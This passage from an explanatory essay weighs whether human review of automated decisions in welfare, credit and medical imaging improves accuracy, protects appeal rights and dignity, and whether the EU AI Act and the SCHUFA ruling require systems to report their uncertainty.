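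The hotline staff in Allegheny County and the radiologists in Sweden showed that Green's claim about what people can do is too general. But their successes support his remedy. If reviewers do well in one workplace and badly in another, an agency cannot assume that its own reviewers will do well, and has to test them. It would also have to repeat the test, because reviewers may become less careful after months of seeing few errors.

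### Appeal, dignity and accountability

Defenders of human review reply that it has purposes other than accuracy. It allows for appeal, so someone accused of benefit fraud can tell a person why the records are misleading. It also respects dignity, since a person who faces losing a home or a job may reasonably want somebody to consider them as an individual. And it makes a named official accountable, because a court can require the official to give reasons. An official no more accurate than the software could still serve all these purposes, which a comparison of error rates would miss.

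These are good reasons to give people access to someone who can listen and change the outcome, but weaker reasons to require an official to approve every decision in a back office, where the affected person never gets to speak. An official who signs a refusal in seconds doesn't make the decision more accurate or give the person a hearing. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that research on oversight usually concentrates on the professional using the system, and asks whether the person subject to the decision can understand and question it.

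Appeals also help only the people who make them, and few people in Michigan appealed the fraud findings against them. A right to human review therefore cannot replace the evidence Green wants agencies to produce before adopting a system.

### Does any of these laws require a system to report its uncertainty?

None of these laws requires a system to report a confidence level for each output. Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a provider's instructions must include the system's tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also include its performance for particular groups of people. This information describes the system in general, so a radiologist cannot use it to identify which of today's 50 scans the software is most likely to have misread.

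A general figure can also go out of date, as it did in the heart-sound experiment. The deployer would have to detect this through its duty to monitor the system.

Providers can still choose to display a system's confidence in its output, and Article 14 may encourage them to, because overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. If legislators made this display compulsory, they would also need to require calibration tests on the deployer's own cases. Otherwise, a system could comply even if it showed high confidence in its errors.

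A credit score is already a probability, but neither Article 22 nor the SCHUFA ruling requires the agency to add the range that Gray recommended. A lender told that a borrower has an estimated 80% chance of repaying may not learn whether the agency based that estimate on 20 years of records or a single phone contract.
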